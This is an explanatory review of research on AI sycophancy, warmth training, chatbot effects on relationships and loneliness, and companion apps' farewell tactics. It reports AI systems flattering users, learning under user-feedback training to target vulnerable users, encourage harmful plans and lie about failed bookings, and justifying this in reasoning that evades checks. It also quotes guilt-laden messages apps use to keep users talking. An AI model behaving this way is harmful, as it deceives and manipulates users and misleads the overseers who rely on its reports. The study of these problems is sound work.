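The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 would keep the blame reply at 30%. The penalty stops training from making the model more sycophantic, but it doesn't remove any sycophancy the model already had. Using it also requires knowing that the user is wrong, which nobody could tell from Maya's message.

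Sycophancy may also have sources other than raters' preferences. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model that became sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model. Six similar methods produced at least as much sycophancy. Filtering out up to 60,000 training examples had little effect on sycophancy, although it worked well against other unwanted behaviour. As the title indicates, a model can pick up sycophancy from another model through training data that looks neutral, so removing obviously flattering replies may not be enough to prevent it.

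### Training on simulated users

Chatbot users rate replies to their own messages, whereas paid raters usually judge replies to other people's. A model trained on users' ratings could therefore learn what pleases each kind of person.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to users simulated by language models and retrained it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error and liked being told that the booking had gone through.

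Despite its earlier safety training, the model learned to encourage the drug users and lie about the bookings within a few rounds of training. This is partly unsurprising, because the researchers had set up the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. In the more important experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded it. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

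Those descriptions implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without this seemingly unfair hint. Any consistent difference between the groups seems to have been enough to produce it.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Having another model filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead began talking users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

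The retrained models also scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. In their written reasoning, the models almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, so the reasoning was not a reliable warning. Tests such as *CogManip*, which look for an ulterior purpose in that reasoning, could miss this kind of manipulation.

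No real people took part, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but it became unstable. Their experiments can't show whether a model would learn to say something like "Nobody in your family understands you", which is rewarded only if Maya comes back for weeks.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version, trained partly on real users' ratings, was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24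 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the user ratings probably amplified the problem.

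This resembles the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. Ratings were the only reward in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, whereas OpenAI used them alongside other rewards. They may still have been enough to disrupt the balance between those rewards.

OpenAI's usual tests of the new model's behaviour generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but they had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the positive user trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

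The trial was badly suited to catching this mistake because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to please people would do well on all three. OpenAI has since promised to measure sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay its release.

### Training models to sound warm

Developers can also make a chatbot warmer without using ratings, by training it on examples of warm replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested what else this training changes.

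The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o make each reply warmer while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o itself on the rewritten conversations. They asked the original and warmer versions of each model the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

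| Questions | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories) | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 points |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, a substantial change given that the original models' rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is well above all of these averages, so it presumably describes the worst cases.

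Warmth training did more damage when users expressed sadness along with their questions, widening the gap between the warm and original models to 11.9 points. The gap narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 percentage points higher than the original models', or 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. The warm models' error rate was already 6.8 points higher on plain questions, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect a stronger tendency to go along with the user.

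#### Ruling out other explanations

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models under every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had cold versions of only two models, and the journal version added GPT-4o.

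Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only slightly, to 7 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, apart from an 8.6-point drop in Llama-8b's knowledge score. A developer who ran only these tests could easily conclude that the new tone had done no harm.

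The comparison with cold training is good evidence that the style of the replies matters, but it doesn't show which part of the style is responsible. The researchers' definition of warmth included empathy, informal language, words such as "we" and validating language, and they acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too. Perhaps the harm comes from validating phrases such as "You're so right to wonder about that" rather than empathetic ones such as "That must be hard". Training a separate model on each element would test this.

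### Was it the warmth or the retraining?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the earlier study needed another control, in which models were trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They collected a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on the original and warm versions of the conversations.

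Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on warm ones. Averaging the researchers' results for all three models on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA gives a drop of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on warm ones. Warm replies reduced accuracy slightly more than the originals for Llama and Qwen, but much less for DeepSeek.

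The two studies are easier to reconcile than the newer one's title suggests. Shi and colleagues used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Ibrahim and colleagues had found signs of general damage in their own smallest model. The models they trained to be cold were much larger and held up well. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, with replies from an early version of ChatGPT that may have been worse than what newer models would write themselves. So retraining alone may explain much of the loss in small models, but it can't explain why large models did worse after training on warm replies than on cold ones.

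The newer study also provides little evidence about sycophancy. The untrained models already gave sycophantic answers about 94 to 96% of the time on its test, so training could hardly increase the rate.

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the case against constant warmth. They wrote 4,803 training examples that resembled the tasks in their tests, then trained each of three models separately on uniformly warm replies and on replies whose tone suited the task, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. Uniform warmth mostly did not change factual accuracy, but it lowered the models' scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, by 23, 9 and 13 points. Training with the varied tone changed the scores by −8, +20 and −6 points.

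Their evidence on emotional messages is less favourable to the *Nature* study. They added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions and found no clear pattern of performance dropping more in warm models than in the originals. The largest drop in medical reasoning was in the original Llama, from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes suggested crisis services instead of answering. The *Nature* study's finding about sadness therefore needs repeating on larger models before anyone relies on it.

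### Keeping warmth without the agreement

The varied tone was also meant to keep warmth where it is useful. It reduced Llama's sycophantic answers from about 96% to 90%, which is still very poor. It didn't reliably make replies more empathetic. Uniformly warm training beat both the varied tone and the original model on empathy in 17 of 18 comparisons.

Changing a model's instructions gives better results. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that scores sycophancy and validation separately. A simulated user sends the chatbot five messages, with increasing pressure. In the paper's running example, a team lead is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and wants the chatbot to agree that it was deliberate. A good reply acknowledges the frustration but explains that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent.

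With ordinary instructions, the eight models tested were sycophantic in 26 to 64% of the relevant conversations. Telling them to put accuracy first made all of them much less sycophantic but often made them cold. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%, but its rate of failing to validate people properly rose from 5.5% to 42%, which a test of sycophancy alone would not detect.

The researchers then wrote instructions that asked for firmness about facts and proportionate warmth, and tried them on four models.

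| Model | Sycophantic with ordinary instructions | Sycophantic when told to be firm and warm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 25% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 8% |

Validation failures were no more common than with ordinary instructions, occurring in at most 2 of 110 conversations for any model. So a model can become much less sycophantic without becoming colder, at least in this test. A tradeoff remains, however, because the instructions that made models colder reduced sycophancy by another 5 to 18 points.

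Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted their instructions to do well on their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere. The sycophancy rates also overstate how often these models flatter people in normal use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke flattery. When they had two candidate scenarios, they kept the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. A language model did the scoring, though it agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

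Most failures came after the first reply, typically when the user insisted without offering new evidence. The warmth studies may have missed such failures because they mostly used single questions, whereas someone as upset as Maya is unlikely to stop after one message.

### Tracing the cause in commercial chatbots

Researchers chose what to change in the controlled experiments, so we can say with some confidence that rewarding agreement produced more of it, and that warm examples made larger models less accurate than cold examples did. The cause is harder to identify in the GPT-4o case because several things changed at once. OpenAI has the best access to the evidence, but it called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish results from versions with one change removed. Retraining the April model without the thumbs-up signal would show how much the ratings contributed.

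We can't tell from a commercial chatbot's behaviour which part of its training caused it, either. A model that blames Maya's sister might have learned this from paid raters, users' ratings, warm example replies or another model's text. The remedy depends on the source, because ignoring users' ratings won't help if the sycophancy came from another model. Pulipaka and colleagues don't consider any fix during training to be established yet.

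Commercial developers may also prevent much of this by rewarding correct answers alongside pleasant ones, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest trying. All five models they trained date from 2024, and companies keep their current training methods largely private. The 8% for GPT-6 Astra is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the instructions that produced it, and a commercial chat product normally runs on instructions chosen by the company.

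## Experiments on people who use affirming or empathetic chatbots

A reply that blames Maya's sister does little harm if Maya ignores it. To find out whether such replies change what people think or do, researchers have to test them on people. The best-known attempt is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March. The researchers measured how often models take the user's side, then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total.

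### How often models approve

Most tests of sycophancy check whether a model accepts a false statement, such as a wrong answer to an exam question. Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, point of view or self-image. A model can do this while disagreeing with the user, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

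The researchers measured social sycophancy with an action endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

Only explicit approval or disapproval counts. The researchers tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three kinds of text.

| What the models responded to | People's endorsement rate | Models' average |
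|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature | No human answers | 47% |

The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure appears to be the average of the three gaps (48, 51 and 47), which would make it a difference in percentage points. The relative gap on requests for advice was larger, with models endorsing the user more than twice as often as people did.

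The rates leave out most of the models' replies. A typical model gave an explicit verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so the 47% in the last row amounts to about one reply in ten. But helping someone with a bad plan without commenting on it can also be a kind of approval. In their 2025 preprint, which describes the methods in more detail, Cheng and colleagues say that other ways of counting the replies gave the same pattern.

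The Reddit result is harder to interpret. People's rate is 0% because the researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had blamed. According to the preprint, the models had to answer these posts with only a verdict, so the 51% doesn't reflect how they would respond in a normal conversation. A model that chose between the two verdicts at random would also have sided with about half of these posters. To show that models favour the user, we also need to know how often they blame posters whom the community had cleared.

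The requests for advice are better evidence, since both people and models answered them freely. However, the human answers came from professional columnists and Reddit users with top-voted comments, who write partly for an audience that may enjoy seeing someone told off.

### Three experiments on conflict

In the first two experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts about a conflict. The community had blamed each poster, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the poster had done, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

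In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after approval than after disapproval. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7 and all the others from 1 to 7. All the differences were statistically significant.

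| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
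| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live chats are closest to ordinary use, and their effects on people's judgements were at most half as large as those in the first experiment. This makes sense, because people know far more about their own conflicts than about one they have just read, and have usually made up their minds already. Still, a difference of one point on a seven-point scale is large for a single conversation.

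Willingness to repair combines three questions: whether the participant should apologise, do something to make things better, and change certain aspects of themselves. The study didn't follow participants to see whether they did any of this. The closest it came to measuring behaviour was a message participants wrote to the other person. Three-quarters of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with half of those who had read approval. But nobody was going to receive it, so apologising had no consequences for the participants.

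A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Neither did labelling the reply as AI-written, although people trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI. This is some evidence that a reply can still influence people who are told it came from a machine and trust it less as a result. It doesn't show whether the influence would survive if people also knew that the researchers had chosen the machine's opinion in advance, because participants weren't told this beforehand.

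Participants often called the approving chatbots "objective" or "fair". Those who rated their adviser as more objective were also more strongly affected by approval. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that sycophancy does more harm when the adviser seems objective. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who finds a reply convincing will probably call it objective afterwards.

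People can notice flattery when researchers ask about it directly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures sycophancy through users' ratings of uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Users rated chatbots designed to be very sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher overall than those designed not to be. The difference was large for agreement and obsequiousness but much smaller for excitement (0.46), so an enthusiastic tone is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is flattering someone. These ratings complement the endorsement rate, which measures what a reply does whether or not the user notices.

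### The missing neutral chatbot

The experiments' most important weakness is the lack of a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues say that approval reduced people's willingness to repair relationships, but they compared it with disapproval. The preprint shows that they instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments therefore can't show whether approval made people more stubborn, disapproval made them more apologetic, or both.

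The researchers acknowledge this problem and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. That is a good reason to measure how people interpret neutral replies, but it doesn't establish which of the two chatbots changed people's minds.

Later evidence suggests that disapproval may have caused part of the effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), again including Cheng and Lee, describe a preregistered experiment in which 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. One conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because someone can see the other side of an argument and still not want to apologise. But if flattery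 strongly distorted how people see their conflicts, we would expect to find that distortion here too.

The researchers also heard only one side of each real conflict discussed in the live chats, so they could not know whether the participant had done anything wrong. They had deliberately asked for ambiguous cases and, unlike with the imagined conflicts, had no community verdict to rely on. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, in which case the disapproving chatbot would have been the harmful one.

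The conversations were also brief, as Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* points out. In Stanford University's account of the research (2026), Cheng says she worries that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. That is plausible, but the effects of one conversation can't show whether it will happen.

### Would a friend do any better?

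In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a comment published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions how the researchers measured and interpreted it. In passages quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng says that top-rated comments and expert replies may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, since people also flatter their friends. Meng adds that making chatbots less sycophantic could make them seem less empathetic, and so less appealing.

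In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues say that the right comparison depends on the role we expect a chatbot to play. People use the same system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, so no single human baseline fits every role. They compared AI with people who had no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as neutral, and they got similar results with crowd workers. They agree that friends might have answered differently.

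That is a reasonable defence of the audit, as long as we read the audit as a comparison with strangers. It can't show that Sam would get more honest advice about his sister from a friend than from a chatbot. The comment is less of a problem for the experiments, because if approval from a chatbot makes people less willing to apologise, it does so whether or not their friends would have approved too. But a friend's approval may differ in practice, because Sam knows that his best friend is biased in his favour and can allow for it, which is harder with a chatbot he thinks is neutral.

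Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and approval separately and found that warmth didn't account for the effects. So developers can't fix sycophancy just by making a chatbot sound colder. A single reply to an imagined conflict can't show whether users would accept a chatbot that is warm but disagrees with them.

### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim and colleagues also studied the effects of repeatedly using a sycophantic chatbot. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The conversations were about choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery is most likely to matter there.

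By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than for people who used the neutral chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

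These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The sycophantic chatbot changed one of the four main outcomes the researchers had named in advance, people's preference for AI advice. It made no significant difference to the other three, which were how well other people seemed to understand them, their intellectual humility, and how favourably they compared themselves with others. Satisfaction with social life was an exploratory outcome, so another team should replicate that finding before anyone relies on it.

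The researchers suggest that sycophantic chatbots raise the standard by which people judge their friends. In one of their shorter studies, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected being understood to take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were again small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations), and the study measured only what people expected from the conversation.

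The sycophantic chatbot's effects in these studies could come from endorsing people's opinions, from acknowledging their feelings, or from both. The researchers created the neutral chatbot used for comparison by having a second model remove both affirming and validating language from each reply. A person who wrote to the neutral chatbot about being left out of a party might therefore get neither "She wanted to hurt you" nor "That must hurt." Developers would need to know what caused the effects, because only endorsement is clearly worth removing.

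### Liking less and wanting more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested friendliness instead of agreement. The participants were the same 2,028 British adults whose use of AI for emotional purposes the AI Security Institute reported. They talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

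The researchers controlled how strongly the model sought a relationship by changing its internal activity:

new activity = original activity + λv

Here v is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to behaviour such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing interest in the user. The strength λ ran from −1, which made the model cold and formal, to +1, which made it very friendly. A user can't easily override this setting by asking the model to behave differently, as they could with written instructions.

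At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Participants never rated the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, people with the friendlier versions were 6 points sadder than the others when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster. Meanwhile, they came to feel less understood by the model. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which "wanting" can separate from "liking" and people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less.

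The comparison with addiction may be too strong. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and it happened with the cold versions too. People often feel a little sad when a routine ends. The randomised comparison shows that friendliness added to the sadness, but six points out of 100 is far less than dependence. Moderately friendly versions had the strongest effects on both enjoyment and attachment, so making a chatbot as affectionate as possible would not maximise its appeal.

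Talking about emotional or personal subjects, rather than politics, also made people rely on the model more. The difference in reliance grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Yet the month of conversations did not discernibly improve psychological or social health.

### Loneliness

Some of the most favourable evidence concerns loneliness. In the Harvard Gazette discussion, Julian De Freitas describes a brief relief from loneliness, which recurred consistently when people used a caring chatbot for a week. He stresses that his team tested what the technology can do, and that a commercial app may have other incentives. His result is compatible with the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, because a chatbot could cheer someone up every evening without making them any less lonely the following week.

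Trials that measure loneliness over several weeks have found little benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games over three weeks and found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But chatbot users reported more desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. The chatbot may have encouraged them to be sociable, or it may have reminded them of what they lacked.

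The largest trial by an AI developer is also difficult to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

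On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time socialising. Everyone used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season might explain them. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels of each.

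That last result doesn't prove that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use. Someone going through a breakup might become lonelier during the month and also talk to ChatGPT more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) lists the questions the researchers registered in advance, which concern voice and topic, not time spent.

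The results for voice and topic are more reliable. After controlling for time spent, people using either voice were less lonely than those using text, and people discussing personal topics were lonelier than those who chose their own topics. These differences were tiny, with coefficients no larger than 0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. Controlling for time may also distort these results, because the voices led people to talk for longer.

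#### Taking the chatbot away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants in the browsers of 625 regular ChatGPT users, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Compared with the one-day block, the two-week block reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and led participants to meet more people in person. It had no significant effect on their emotional state.

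Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so the study provides little evidence about comforting replies. Zhao and colleagues suggest that, without AI, some people asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with coworkers. If they are right, a chatbot can make someone lonelier by answering ordinary questions, even without flattering them.

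The results call for caution, partly because participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks and may have expected to feel better for it. Also, only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey of the two-week period, compared with 86% of the two-week group. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16, although people could use AI again. Lasting new habits could explain the increase, but so could further dropout.

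#### Longer than a month

The randomised trials last four weeks at most, so the evidence for longer periods comes from surveys. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to artificial characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They report that continued companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, partly through less contact with people.

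A year is a much more realistic period, but this was not an experiment, so people whose friendships were already failing may have turned to Character.AI for company. 63% of the original group didn't answer the second survey, and those who did may differ from those who lost interest.

Whether chatbots appear to help or harm people can also depend on which outcome a study measures. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less.

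The table compares the main designs.

| Study | Length | People | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | One conversation | 800 | Disapproving chatbot | Felt more in the right, less willing to repair |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks | 625 | One-day break from AI | Less lonely without AI, no change in emotional state |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | 1,364 | Neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | More inclined to ask AI for advice, less satisfied socially |
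| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | 2,028 | Colder versions of the same model | More attached, no benefit to health |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | 981 | Text instead of voice, other topics | Tiny differences in loneliness |
| *Living with AI Companions* | About a year | 439 | None | Companionship predicted lower wellbeing |

### Why people may prefer replies that don't help them

One reason is that people rate a reply just after reading it. If Maya feels better at once, she will give it a high rating, and she can't change that rating a month later when she misses her sister. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a one-day test would have put the friendlier models' advantage at nearly three times what it was after twenty conversations.

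A bad reply may also harm someone other than the user. Maya's sister might lose a relationship because of a conversation she never saw and was never asked to rate. As the training experiments showed, developers who reward high ratings can end up with a model that serves the rater but harms everyone else.

Users rarely see what another kind of chatbot would have told them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many people therefore seem to choose the sycophantic chatbot for the feeling it gives them. They can judge that feeling after three messages, but not how the chatbot will affect their friendships.

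None of this proves that users are worse off overall. Comfort is worth something even if it doesn't last, and the longer trials found no harm to mood. The evidence for harm consists of small changes in people's social lives and three short experiments on willingness to repair a conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. That would be true only if the effects persist, and no trial has yet run long enough to find out.

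### Why these outcomes don't prove manipulation

A change in someone's beliefs isn't enough to show manipulation, because good advice changes beliefs too. Maya might feel more in the right after a chatbot helps her remember what her sister actually promised. She might become attached to it for the same reasons people become attached to a good listener. The study of people who gave up ChatGPT suggests that a chatbot can affect loneliness just by being useful.

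On Michael Klenk's account, manipulation is indifference to the other person's reasons. Both chatbots in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues fit this description, since one was instructed to approve of whatever the participant had done and the other to condemn it. The approving chatbot made people less willing to apologise and the disapproving one made them more willing, so we can't tell whether a chatbot is manipulative from the direction of its effect.

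People preferred the approving chatbot, but that doesn't show it was manipulative either, because people also prefer a doctor who listens. To show that, researchers would need evidence of both how the chatbot affects people and how it selects its replies. They could examine the second by testing whether its opinion changes when the facts do.

These experiments could also test whether the chatbot's influence depends on concealment. At the end of the live chats, Cheng and colleagues told all participants that the researchers had decided in advance whether the chatbot would agree or disagree. Asking participants again at that point how right they felt would have been a simple, direct test. If their confidence fell back once they knew that the chatbot would have approved of almost anything, then its influence had depended on their not knowing this.

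## Observation of products in use

Researchers told the chatbots in those experiments how to behave, so the results can't show how often commercial products behave that way. To find out, researchers have tested apps that anyone can download, asked clinicians to assess models acting as counsellors, and searched records of real conversations.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer an artificial friend or partner. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, examines what these apps do when someone tries to leave. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that a goodbye makes the user's wish very clear. If the app then tries to keep them talking, it is working against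 that wish.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in the other two sets, which came from the wellness app Flourish and an earlier experiment on loneliness. Among some of the longest conversations, the figure was above 50%. The researchers conclude that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye. But they searched each conversation from start to finish, so longer conversations also gave them more chances to find a match.

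#### The audit

Next, the researchers tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion, and then the researchers sent a prewritten farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app. Two of the researchers read the companions' replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
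|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "By the way I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Acting as if the user needs permission to leave | Pretends to seize the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
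| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on talking | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, while Flourish used none. The average for the other five apps is 37.4%, which is the study's best-known result. In their abstract, the researchers give that figure for all 1,200 farewells, but including Flourish's 200 lowers it to 31%. They also call the farewells "real", although no real user sent them.

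Using a simulated user was sensible because it let the researchers test every app in much the same way. But the 37% measures how the apps respond to a stranger after a few messages. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might receive more of these replies or fewer.

The cause of these tactics is also unclear. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and on Character.ai users create the characters. A character that grabs someone's arm may be playing a possessive lover because its creator wrote it that way, imitating fiction, or following the company's instructions. The researchers leave this question to future work. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without these tactics, but one app with a different purpose isn't enough to show that the other companies' business models cause them.

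The two coders agreed almost perfectly, which shows that they applied their categories consistently, but not that every category should be called manipulation. The most common tactic included replies like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say at the end of a pleasant evening. Even excluding that category, the five apps responded to about a quarter of farewells with one of the other tactics.

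#### Do the tactics keep people talking?

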